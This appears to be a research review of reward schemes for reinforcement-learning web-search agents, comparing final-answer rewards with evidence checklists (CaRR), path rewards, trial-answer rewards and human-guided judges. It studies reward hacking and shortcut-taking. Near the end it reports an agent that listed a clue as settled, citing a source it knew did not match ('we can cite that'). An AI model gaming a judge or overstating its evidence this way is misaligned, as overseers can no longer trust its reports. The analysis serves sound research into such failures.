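The developers built each chain by starting from a single-hop question, removing the direct link between its subject and its answer, and finding the shortest remaining path. They kept a question only if a language model failed it from memory, solved it with all the evidence, and failed it when any one piece of evidence was missing. People then checked the logic. The last automatic test directly checks that every hop matters. MuSiQue's blanked-name test does this one link at a time.

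However, a correct answer doesn't prove that the evidence establishes it. Chad's stepmother is presumably married to Chad's father, but this identifies Kane's father only if the brothers have the same father. Whether the search is sound depends on how much a reader is willing to assume, as it did with Jed Hoyer's age.

WebDetective also gives credit for routes that its developers didn't plan. One question asks which compilation album contains the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The planned chain goes from a novel to a single to the album. An agent could also find the album on the discography page of the band, Belle and Sebastian. A scoring rule that accepted only the planned pages would wrongly mark that search as faulty. WebDetective instead uses a judge model to decide whether the pages the agent visited are enough to answer the question.

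WebDetective's developers tested 25 models in 2025, and the best, OpenAI's o3-Pro, answered 56.0% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered 24.0% correctly, but by WebDetective's measure, which counts both the pages a model visited and the facts it could recall, it had enough knowledge for only 16.0%. By this measure, at least a third of its correct answers came without enough support. The measure may have missed some facts the model knew, because it tested the model's memory one link at a time. The developers ran the closed-book test only on Qwen3-235B, so GPT-OSS-120B may also have remembered some answers directly.

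The masking that blocks shortcuts makes WebDetective a controlled test but limits its use for training, because an agent trained on it learns to search a version of Wikipedia with the easiest evidence removed.

### What it costs to close the shortcuts

Weakening each clue increases the risk that the whole question no longer has a single answer. Deng and colleagues had three annotators check 50 FORT questions from each of three groups. For the groups the program had revised, the annotators also checked the original drafts.

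| Questions | Reference answer correct | Only one valid answer | Wording unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without revision | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Solved too quickly, before revision | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| The same, after revision | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Not solved at all, before revision | 88% | 72% | 74% |
| The same, after revision | 94% | 90% | 88% |

Closing shortcuts made the quickly solved drafts slightly worse on all three checks, although a single question changes a score by two points here. More than a quarter of the unsolved drafts had several valid answers, which is a bigger problem. One asked about a politician whose party had its headquarters in "a certain European capital" and was a junior coalition partner to a party founded in "a certain year". An unrelated politician also fitted this description, so the revision placed the capital in a federal republic in Central Europe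 and the founding in the middle of the 20th century. The audit covers only drafts that revision repaired, and 60% of the unsolved drafts remained unsolved after revision.

A question with a second valid answer is especially harmful with a final-answer reward. If eight attempts all search soundly but half reach the valid answer that isn't the reference, GRPO gives those four an advantage of −1 and the other four +1. It then discourages good searches as strongly as it encourages them, when the attempts differ only in which valid answer they found. A group in which a shortcut leads to the reference answer and sound searches lead to the other would be worse, because the update would favour the shortcut.

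The wording also becomes less like anything a person would ask. FORT's suggestions for hiding a value include calling Canada "a country in North America that does not border Mexico", which also describes Cuba and Panama, and calling the age of 42 a multiple of six. People searching for something they remember only vaguely rarely remember a number by its factors. MuSiQue's chains can be just as awkward. One question is about the number of Germans in the former colony of Prazeres's country that is on the same continent as Aruba. The colony is Brazil and the reference answer is 5 million, though a solver might reasonably ask whether that means German citizens or people of German descent.

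People also scored lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, with 78.0 F1 against 84.5. The same workers answered both sets through the same interface, so the difference probably comes from the questions. Some of it must come from the additional hops, and some may come from unclear wording or reference answers that are only one of several reasonable choices.

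## Rewards that check the search as well as the answer

An agent can still answer a carefully written question correctly by luck or from memory, and a reward based only on the final answer then gives it full credit. Some researchers have therefore changed the reward. VERITAS scores the agent's reasoning, and DeSA rewards retrieval before answers. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), which turns each question into a list of facts and rewards the agent for supporting them with evidence.

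### A checklist of single facts

CaRR is for agents that end with an explanation citing web pages, followed by a short answer. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the entities the agent has to find. The Lomako question would give two:

1. The Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala exists to protect E1.
2. E0 is the former name of E1.

E0 always stands for the final answer. After each attempt, a second language model acts as judge, and the check has three steps:

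1. The judge looks for the name of each entity in the agent's explanation. A fact stays on the list only if the agent has named every entity in it. The names don't have to match the ones the question's writer had in mind.
2. A program collects the text that the agent saw on its cited pages, up to a limit of 20 pages. The judge decides whether this text supports each remaining fact.
3. A program links facts that share an entity and keeps only those that connect to the final answer.

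The checklist score is the share of facts that pass all three steps. An agent that cites only the bonobo's page, which doesn't mention the reserve, would pass the second fact and score 0.5. An agent that cites a page showing that the reserve protects the bonobo, but nothing to support the former name, would score 0, because the second fact, which should link the first to the answer, has no support.

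The reward for an attempt is

$$R = R_o\,\big(0.7 + 0.3\,\hat{R}_r\big)$$

where R_o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R̂_r is the attempt's checklist score divided by the best score in its group. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its evidence.

### The eight attempts again

In the Schmeichel group, three attempts used a sound search, three took a shortcut and two were wrong. Suppose the shortcut satisfies a quarter of the facts, as it might by copying the last hop of a four-hop question.

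| Attempts | Advantage, final-answer reward | CaRR reward | Advantage, CaRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sound | +0.58 | 1 | +0.84 |
| 3 shortcut | +0.58 | 0.775 | +0.28 |
| 2 wrong | −1.73 | 0 | −1.68 |

Training now favours the sound attempts three times as strongly as the shortcuts, but it still reinforces the shortcuts, because any right answer earns at least 0.7 and the group's average is only 0.67. In a group of eight right answers, half sound and half shortcut, the sound attempts get an advantage of +1 and the shortcuts get −1, so training discourages the shortcuts. A final-answer reward would give no signal in that group.

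With these rewards, a shortcut gets a negative advantage only if the group contains more than 3.4 sound attempts for every wrong one, a ratio that groups rarely reach on hard questions.

With a weight of 0.3, the shortcut also earns a higher average reward. This again assumes that each hop succeeds 80% of the time, and that a one-hop shortcut satisfies half the facts in a two-hop question and a quarter of the facts in a four-hop question.

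| Average reward | Sound search | Shortcut, final-answer reward | Shortcut, CaRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop question | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Four-hop question | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The sound search would come out ahead only with a weight above 0.4 on the two-hop question and above 0.65 on the four-hop one.

Dividing by the group's best score also means that if every correct attempt takes the same shortcut, those attempts have the best score and earn the full reward. For example, a single lucky answer among seven wrong ones gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would without the checklist.

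### What CaRR changed in training

Zhang, Lv and colleagues first trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters to imitate a stronger agent, then trained them on 2,234 generated multi-hop questions. The table gives the larger model's accuracy in percent on four tests of web research. Attempts were limited to 64,000 tokens (64k), as in training, or 128,000 (128k).

| 30-billion-parameter model | BrowseComp, 64k | BrowseComp, 128k | BrowseComp-ZH, 128k | xbench-DeepSearch, 128k | GAIA, 128k |
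|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| Final-answer reward | 16.0 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| CaRR | 17.9 | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

On BrowseComp, the 1.9-point gap at 64k could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.5 points if each score comes from one pass through the 1,266 questions. The 5.9-point gap at 128k is too large to be due to chance. At 128k, the model scored lower on two tests after final-answer training than before it, but the drops are small enough to be noise.

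The final-answer agent's tool calls fell during training, apart from a brief rise, while the CaRR agent's fell at first and then kept rising. Zhang, Lv and colleagues also ran the checklist on BrowseComp questions that all the agents solved within 64k tokens. The figures are averages per question.

| 30-billion-parameter model | Pages cited | Facts with cited support | Facts also linked to the answer | Facts in the question |
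|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| Final-answer reward | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| CaRR | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 10.1 |

This is one of the few measurements of the same agent's evidence before and after final-answer training, and the evidence was thinner afterward. The agent never trained on the checklist, so training did not reward gaming it, but the drop may only reflect shorter explanations. The CaRR agent scored higher on the measure used to train it, but still linked only about half of the facts to its answer.

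One case-study question leads from a fundraising body through a hospital, the city of Kingston, Ontario, and its bus terminal to a highway, and asks who took over a scenic section of road in the early 1970s. The final-answer agent gave the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, after 21 rounds, but it considered Ottawa and St. Paul and never identified the city. The CaRR agent took 41 rounds and cited a page for every link.

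The shorter search was incomplete, but it may not have been faulty. The last few clues describe the road closely, and the agent cited a page that records the transfer.

The final-answer agent made a more obvious error on a BrowseComp question about two married spies, which asks for the nationality of a journalist whom one of them helped with a novel. The agent identified neither spy, settled on an American columnist who writes spy novels, and answered "American". The CaRR agent found the right journalist, an Australian, after 54 rounds.

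### How much weight the evidence can carry

The eight-attempt example suggests a larger weight for the checklist, but the experiments with the 4-billion-parameter model found a limit.

| Version of CaRR | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0 (final answer only) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Weight 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| Weight 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
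| Weight 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |
| Weight 0.3, without the link to the answer | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Weight 0.3, checklist credit for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Zhang, Lv and colleagues suggest that a weight of 0.5 distracts the model from finding the right answer. Without the link to the answer, agents learned to collect entities that fitted single facts but were unrelated to the answer.

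The last row has the lowest score on every test except BrowseComp, where only the weight of 0.1 scored lower. It shows the problem that *CoRPO* describes, in which a wrong attempt with partial credit can score above its group's average when few attempts are right.

### Credit for following a path

CaRR checks the facts and leaves the route to the agent. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-P1*, reward the route. A strong language model first attempts each training question several times, and a vote among language models reduces the successful attempts to a reference path of essential steps. The agent has to write a plan before it searches, and a judge model scores the attempt in two ways:

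$$S_{\text{ref}} = \frac{c}{m}\times\frac{c}{a}, \qquad S_{\text{self}} = q\times\frac{e}{p}\times\frac{e}{a}$$

The agent gets one score for how many steps of the reference path it covers, in any order, and another for how many steps of its own plan it carries out. Unnecessary actions lower both scores. A judge also rates the plan. The reward gives the higher of the two scores a weight of 0.3 and the final answer a weight of 0.6. Using the higher score protects an agent that finds a better route than the reference.

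It may also protect shortcuts. On the Lomako question, an agent that goes straight to the bonobo's page covers one of two reference steps in one action and scores 0.5. But if the agent planned only that step, its own-plan score is q, which could be close to 1 unless the judge marks the plan down. The reference path can also contain a shortcut, because it comes from attempts selected for their correct answers and cut to the fewest steps.

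Unlike CaRR, Search-P1 gives wrong answers partial credit, which raised accuracy by 1.2 points on single-hop questions and 3.5 on multi-hop ones. The two methods may differ on partial credit because they use different training questions. Search-P1 uses HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which a model answers correctly more often than CaRR's long web questions, so a wrong attempt is less likely to score above its group's average.

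With a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues report an average accuracy of 47.3% over seven datasets, compared with 39.6% for Search-R1. They count an answer as right if it contains the reference answer, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. But their averages for Search-R1, 39.6% with this model and 33.6% with a smaller one, are the same as the exact-match averages that Wang and colleagues list in *Beyond Outcome Reward*. If Xia and colleagues compared their own lenient scores with exact-match scores, part of the 7.7-point gain comes from the more lenient scoring.

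The gains averaged about 12 points on the three datasets of general questions, which mostly need one search, and about 5 points on the four multi-hop datasets, where the search path should matter more. The study doesn't measure whether the searches became sounder.

### Credit for making the question answerable

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, do without a reference path. After each search, the agent's own model tries to answer the question from what it has collected so far. A program scores this trial answer against the reference, and the search earns

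$$r_t = 0.5\,(\gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1})$$

where γ_t is the score of the trial answer after search t, and γ_0 is its score before any search. The final answer earns its own score on top. If the model already knows the answer, γ_0 is 1 and later searches can't earn anything, so the agent gets no credit for looking up what it remembers.

The formula doesn't distinguish shortcuts from sound searches. On the Schmeichel question, an agent that first finds the father still can't answer, so its first search earns 0 and its second earns 0.5. An agent that takes the shortcut earns the same 0.5 with its only search. The totals match because the search rewards over a whole attempt add up to 0.5(γ_T − γ_0), which depends only on the first and last trial answers. The formula also counts a lucky trial answer to a yes/no question as progress.

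The OASES agent averaged 50.0 F1 over five datasets, compared with 45.9 for the best competitor, R1-Searcher. Ablations measure how much of this lead comes from the reward.

| Version (F1) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OASES | 60.6 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| No search reward, no training on trial answers | 58.4 | 58.0 | 28.8 |
| Search reward, with GPT-4o giving the trial answers | 57.4 | 58.8 | 28.2 |

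On HotpotQA, the version without either addition scored about 3 points above R1-Searcher's 55.6, and using both additions raised the score by another 2 points. With GPT-4o as a fixed evaluator, training with the search reward produced lower scores than training without it on two of the three datasets. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the evaluator must be trained alongside the agent, because a fixed one stops matching the agent's behaviour.

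### A judge with a human example

*HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to image search, where an agent zooms in on parts of a large picture to answer a question about a small detail. People first answered 1,104 of the training questions while a program recorded where they pointed and zoomed. A judge model compares each of the agent's attempts with the human search of the same image and gives the attempt a score between 0 and 1. The reward is this score for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

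Unlike CaRR, HaPRL does not guarantee 0.7 for a right answer. If the shortcuts in the group of eight scored 0.25 and the sound searches 1, the advantages would be +1.26 for the sound searches, −0.52 for the shortcuts and −1.11 for the wrong answers. A shortcut in that group would lose credit whenever it scored below 0.6. Few attempts probably score that low, since the judge's scores averaged 0.82 for right answers from an agent trained only on final answers.

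Chen and colleagues report that final-answer training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 28.6% on the hardest of six tests, while the judged quality of the searches behind its right answers fell by 8.4%. Both figures are relative changes. Accuracy rose from 6.60% to 8.49%, which matches 7 and 9 right answers out of 106 questions, so the fall in search quality, from 71.5 to 65.6 out of 100, is based on only a handful of searches. Across all six tests, search quality was 82.0 before training and 82.1 after. These results are weak evidence that final-answer training makes searches worse, and somewhat better evidence that it doesn't improve them.

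HaPRL's own gains are clearer. The same model averaged 44.3% over the six tests with HaPRL, compared with 34.0% with final-answer training. Without the human example, the judge raised the average by only 2.4 points instead of 10.3. When the judge was given the human search for a different question, accuracy fell to 28.6%, which is worse than with no reference.

Chen and colleagues also continued training two agents on final answers alone. The agent first trained with HaPRL gained 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the one first trained on final answers. Final-answer training may therefore build on the search habits an agent already has, although each result seems to come from one short training run. Image search rarely involves linked hops, so the result may not hold for multi-hop questions.

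### Where the plain reward does as well

Some researchers deliberately keep the final-answer reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes one such recipe and points out that earlier recipes never varied the reward in a controlled way.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, ran a controlled comparison in May 2026. They trained agents on the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, using GRPO and the same search tools, and changed only how the reward reached the individual steps. Besides Search-R1's final-answer reward, they tested three methods:

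- GiGPO compares steps that different attempts took from similar situations.
- Tree-GRPO branches several attempts from the same midpoint and compares how they end.
- IGPO rewards each search for raising the probability that the model gives to the reference answer.

The table gives average exact-match scores over five test sets. "Native" is the tool-call format the model learned in earlier training.

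| Starting model and format | Final answer only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1's format | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1's format | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model, Search-R1's format | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

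The plain reward came first in three of the five settings and last in one. Even the result in the fourth row is uncertain, because when Zhao, Ding and colleagues doubled the training batch from 32 to 64 questions in that setting, the final-answer agent's score rose from 39.6 to 44.9, moving it from third place to first.

These results are a serious objection to methods that only redistribute credit for the final answer among the steps. They are less relevant to CaRR and HaPRL, because none of the three methods tested checks whether the evidence supports the answer. IGPO is similar to OASES, which doesn't check this either. The questions are also short, with a limit of four searches in the main experiments, while CaRR's agents worked through dozens of rounds. Checking the evidence may matter more for questions with ten conditions than for those with two.

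The researchers also compared the agents' queries with the untrained model's. At each step of a trained agent's search, they gave the untrained model the same history and asked it for the next query. The untrained model's figures are in brackets.

| Training | Supporting documents found | Overlap with earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 37.2% (41.7%) | 4.2% (7.9%) |
| GiGPO | 49.6% (40.0%) | 10.5% (7.6%) |
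| IGPO | 43.1% (43.6%) | 40.2% (36.0%) |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.8% (42.6%) | 26.5% (8.7%) |

Final-answer training made the queries somewhat worse at finding the supporting documents but nearly halved the repetition. GiGPO and IGPO also reward the steps. GiGPO found more of the documents but made the fewest searches, while IGPO made the most searches but often retrieved the same pages again.

### Questions whose evidence was missing

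The same study found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 and many later agents search lacks 295,331 of the supporting documents for the three datasets. Of the 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had gold evidence that no search could retrieve. The final-answer agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once in eight attempts. It was right every time on 831, which gives GRPO no signal, and only sometimes on the other 866. On those 866, nearly a tenth of the training questions, GRPO therefore rewarded answers that probably came from memory or luck, although in some cases another page may have held the same fact.

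Zhao, Ding and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained the agents. They also trained agents on the old copy without the 3,321 questions. The table gives average exact-match scores, all measured on the repaired copy.

| Training | Old copy, all questions | Old copy, affected questions removed | Repaired copy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 43.7 | 46.1 | 49.5 |
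| GiGPO | 44.1 | 45.8 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.9 | 44.6 |

Repairing the copy improved results by 2.1 to 5.8 points. The researchers conclude that the repair matters more than the choice of algorithm, but the best and worst algorithms on the repaired copy are 4.9 points apart, and the improvement exceeded that gap for only two of the four methods.

The middle column is more relevant to faulty searches. Removing more than a third of the training questions improved every agent, by 1.7 to 4.2 points. This is good evidence that rewarding right answers hurts training when the evidence can't be retrieved, and a team can avoid the problem without a judge model. Search-P1 also used the 2018 copy, so its comparison with Search-R1 may be affected by the same gaps.

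CaRR's formula would not have solved this problem. If no attempt can find the evidence, every right answer earns 0.7 and every wrong answer earns 0, which gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. HaPRL's multiplication would work better if the judge gave every unsupported answer a score near 0.

### What a judge can miss

A judge's mistakes affect every reward that uses it. Zhang, Lv and colleagues checked CaRR's judge by hand on 10 attempts and found it right on 97.7% of the entity names and 95.1% of the facts. If errors on facts were independent, the judge would get at least one fact wrong in about 40% of attempts at a ten-fact question. A single error can matter a great deal when the attempts in a group are otherwise equal. Suppose all eight attempts satisfy all ten facts, but the judge wrongly fails one fact in one attempt. That attempt earns 0.97 and the others earn 1, so GRPO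 gives it an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer.

Judging also takes a lot of computation. CaRR's training involved about 53,600 attempts, and the judge must read the explanation and the cited pages for each right answer. OASES needs an additional answer after every search, and HaPRL needs people to search the images first. *ARBOR* (2026), which describes another reward for the search process, notes that training a separate model to score intermediate steps can require rerunning searches from the middle of an attempt, which takes a prohibitive amount of computation. It proposes general criteria that many questions can share, and updates them as the agent changes. CaRR writes a new checklist for every question, and this works only if the question states all its conditions.

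An agent can also learn to satisfy the judge without searching better. Xia and colleagues found that putting too much weight on the search path raised path scores but lowered accuracy. The CaRR agent's attempt at the spy question is a small example. The husband in the question blew his cover to a group of foreign officers, but the agent's source described an old acquaintance instead. The agent noted the difference, decided "we can cite that", and listed the clue as settled.

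CaRR checks what the agent cites at the end, and the order of the search doesn't affect the score. An agent can therefore guess the answer first, look for pages that fit it, and pass every check. That search is sound if the pages rule out other answers, and the checklist helps because it counts every condition the agent left unchecked. But the judge only tests whether the cited text supports the agent's candidate, so it doesn't check whether the question has a second valid answer.

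The checklist can also lower the score of a good search. On the Kaiser Ventures question, an agent that cites a page on the company's founding has established the answer, but it loses credit for every other description it didn't confirm.
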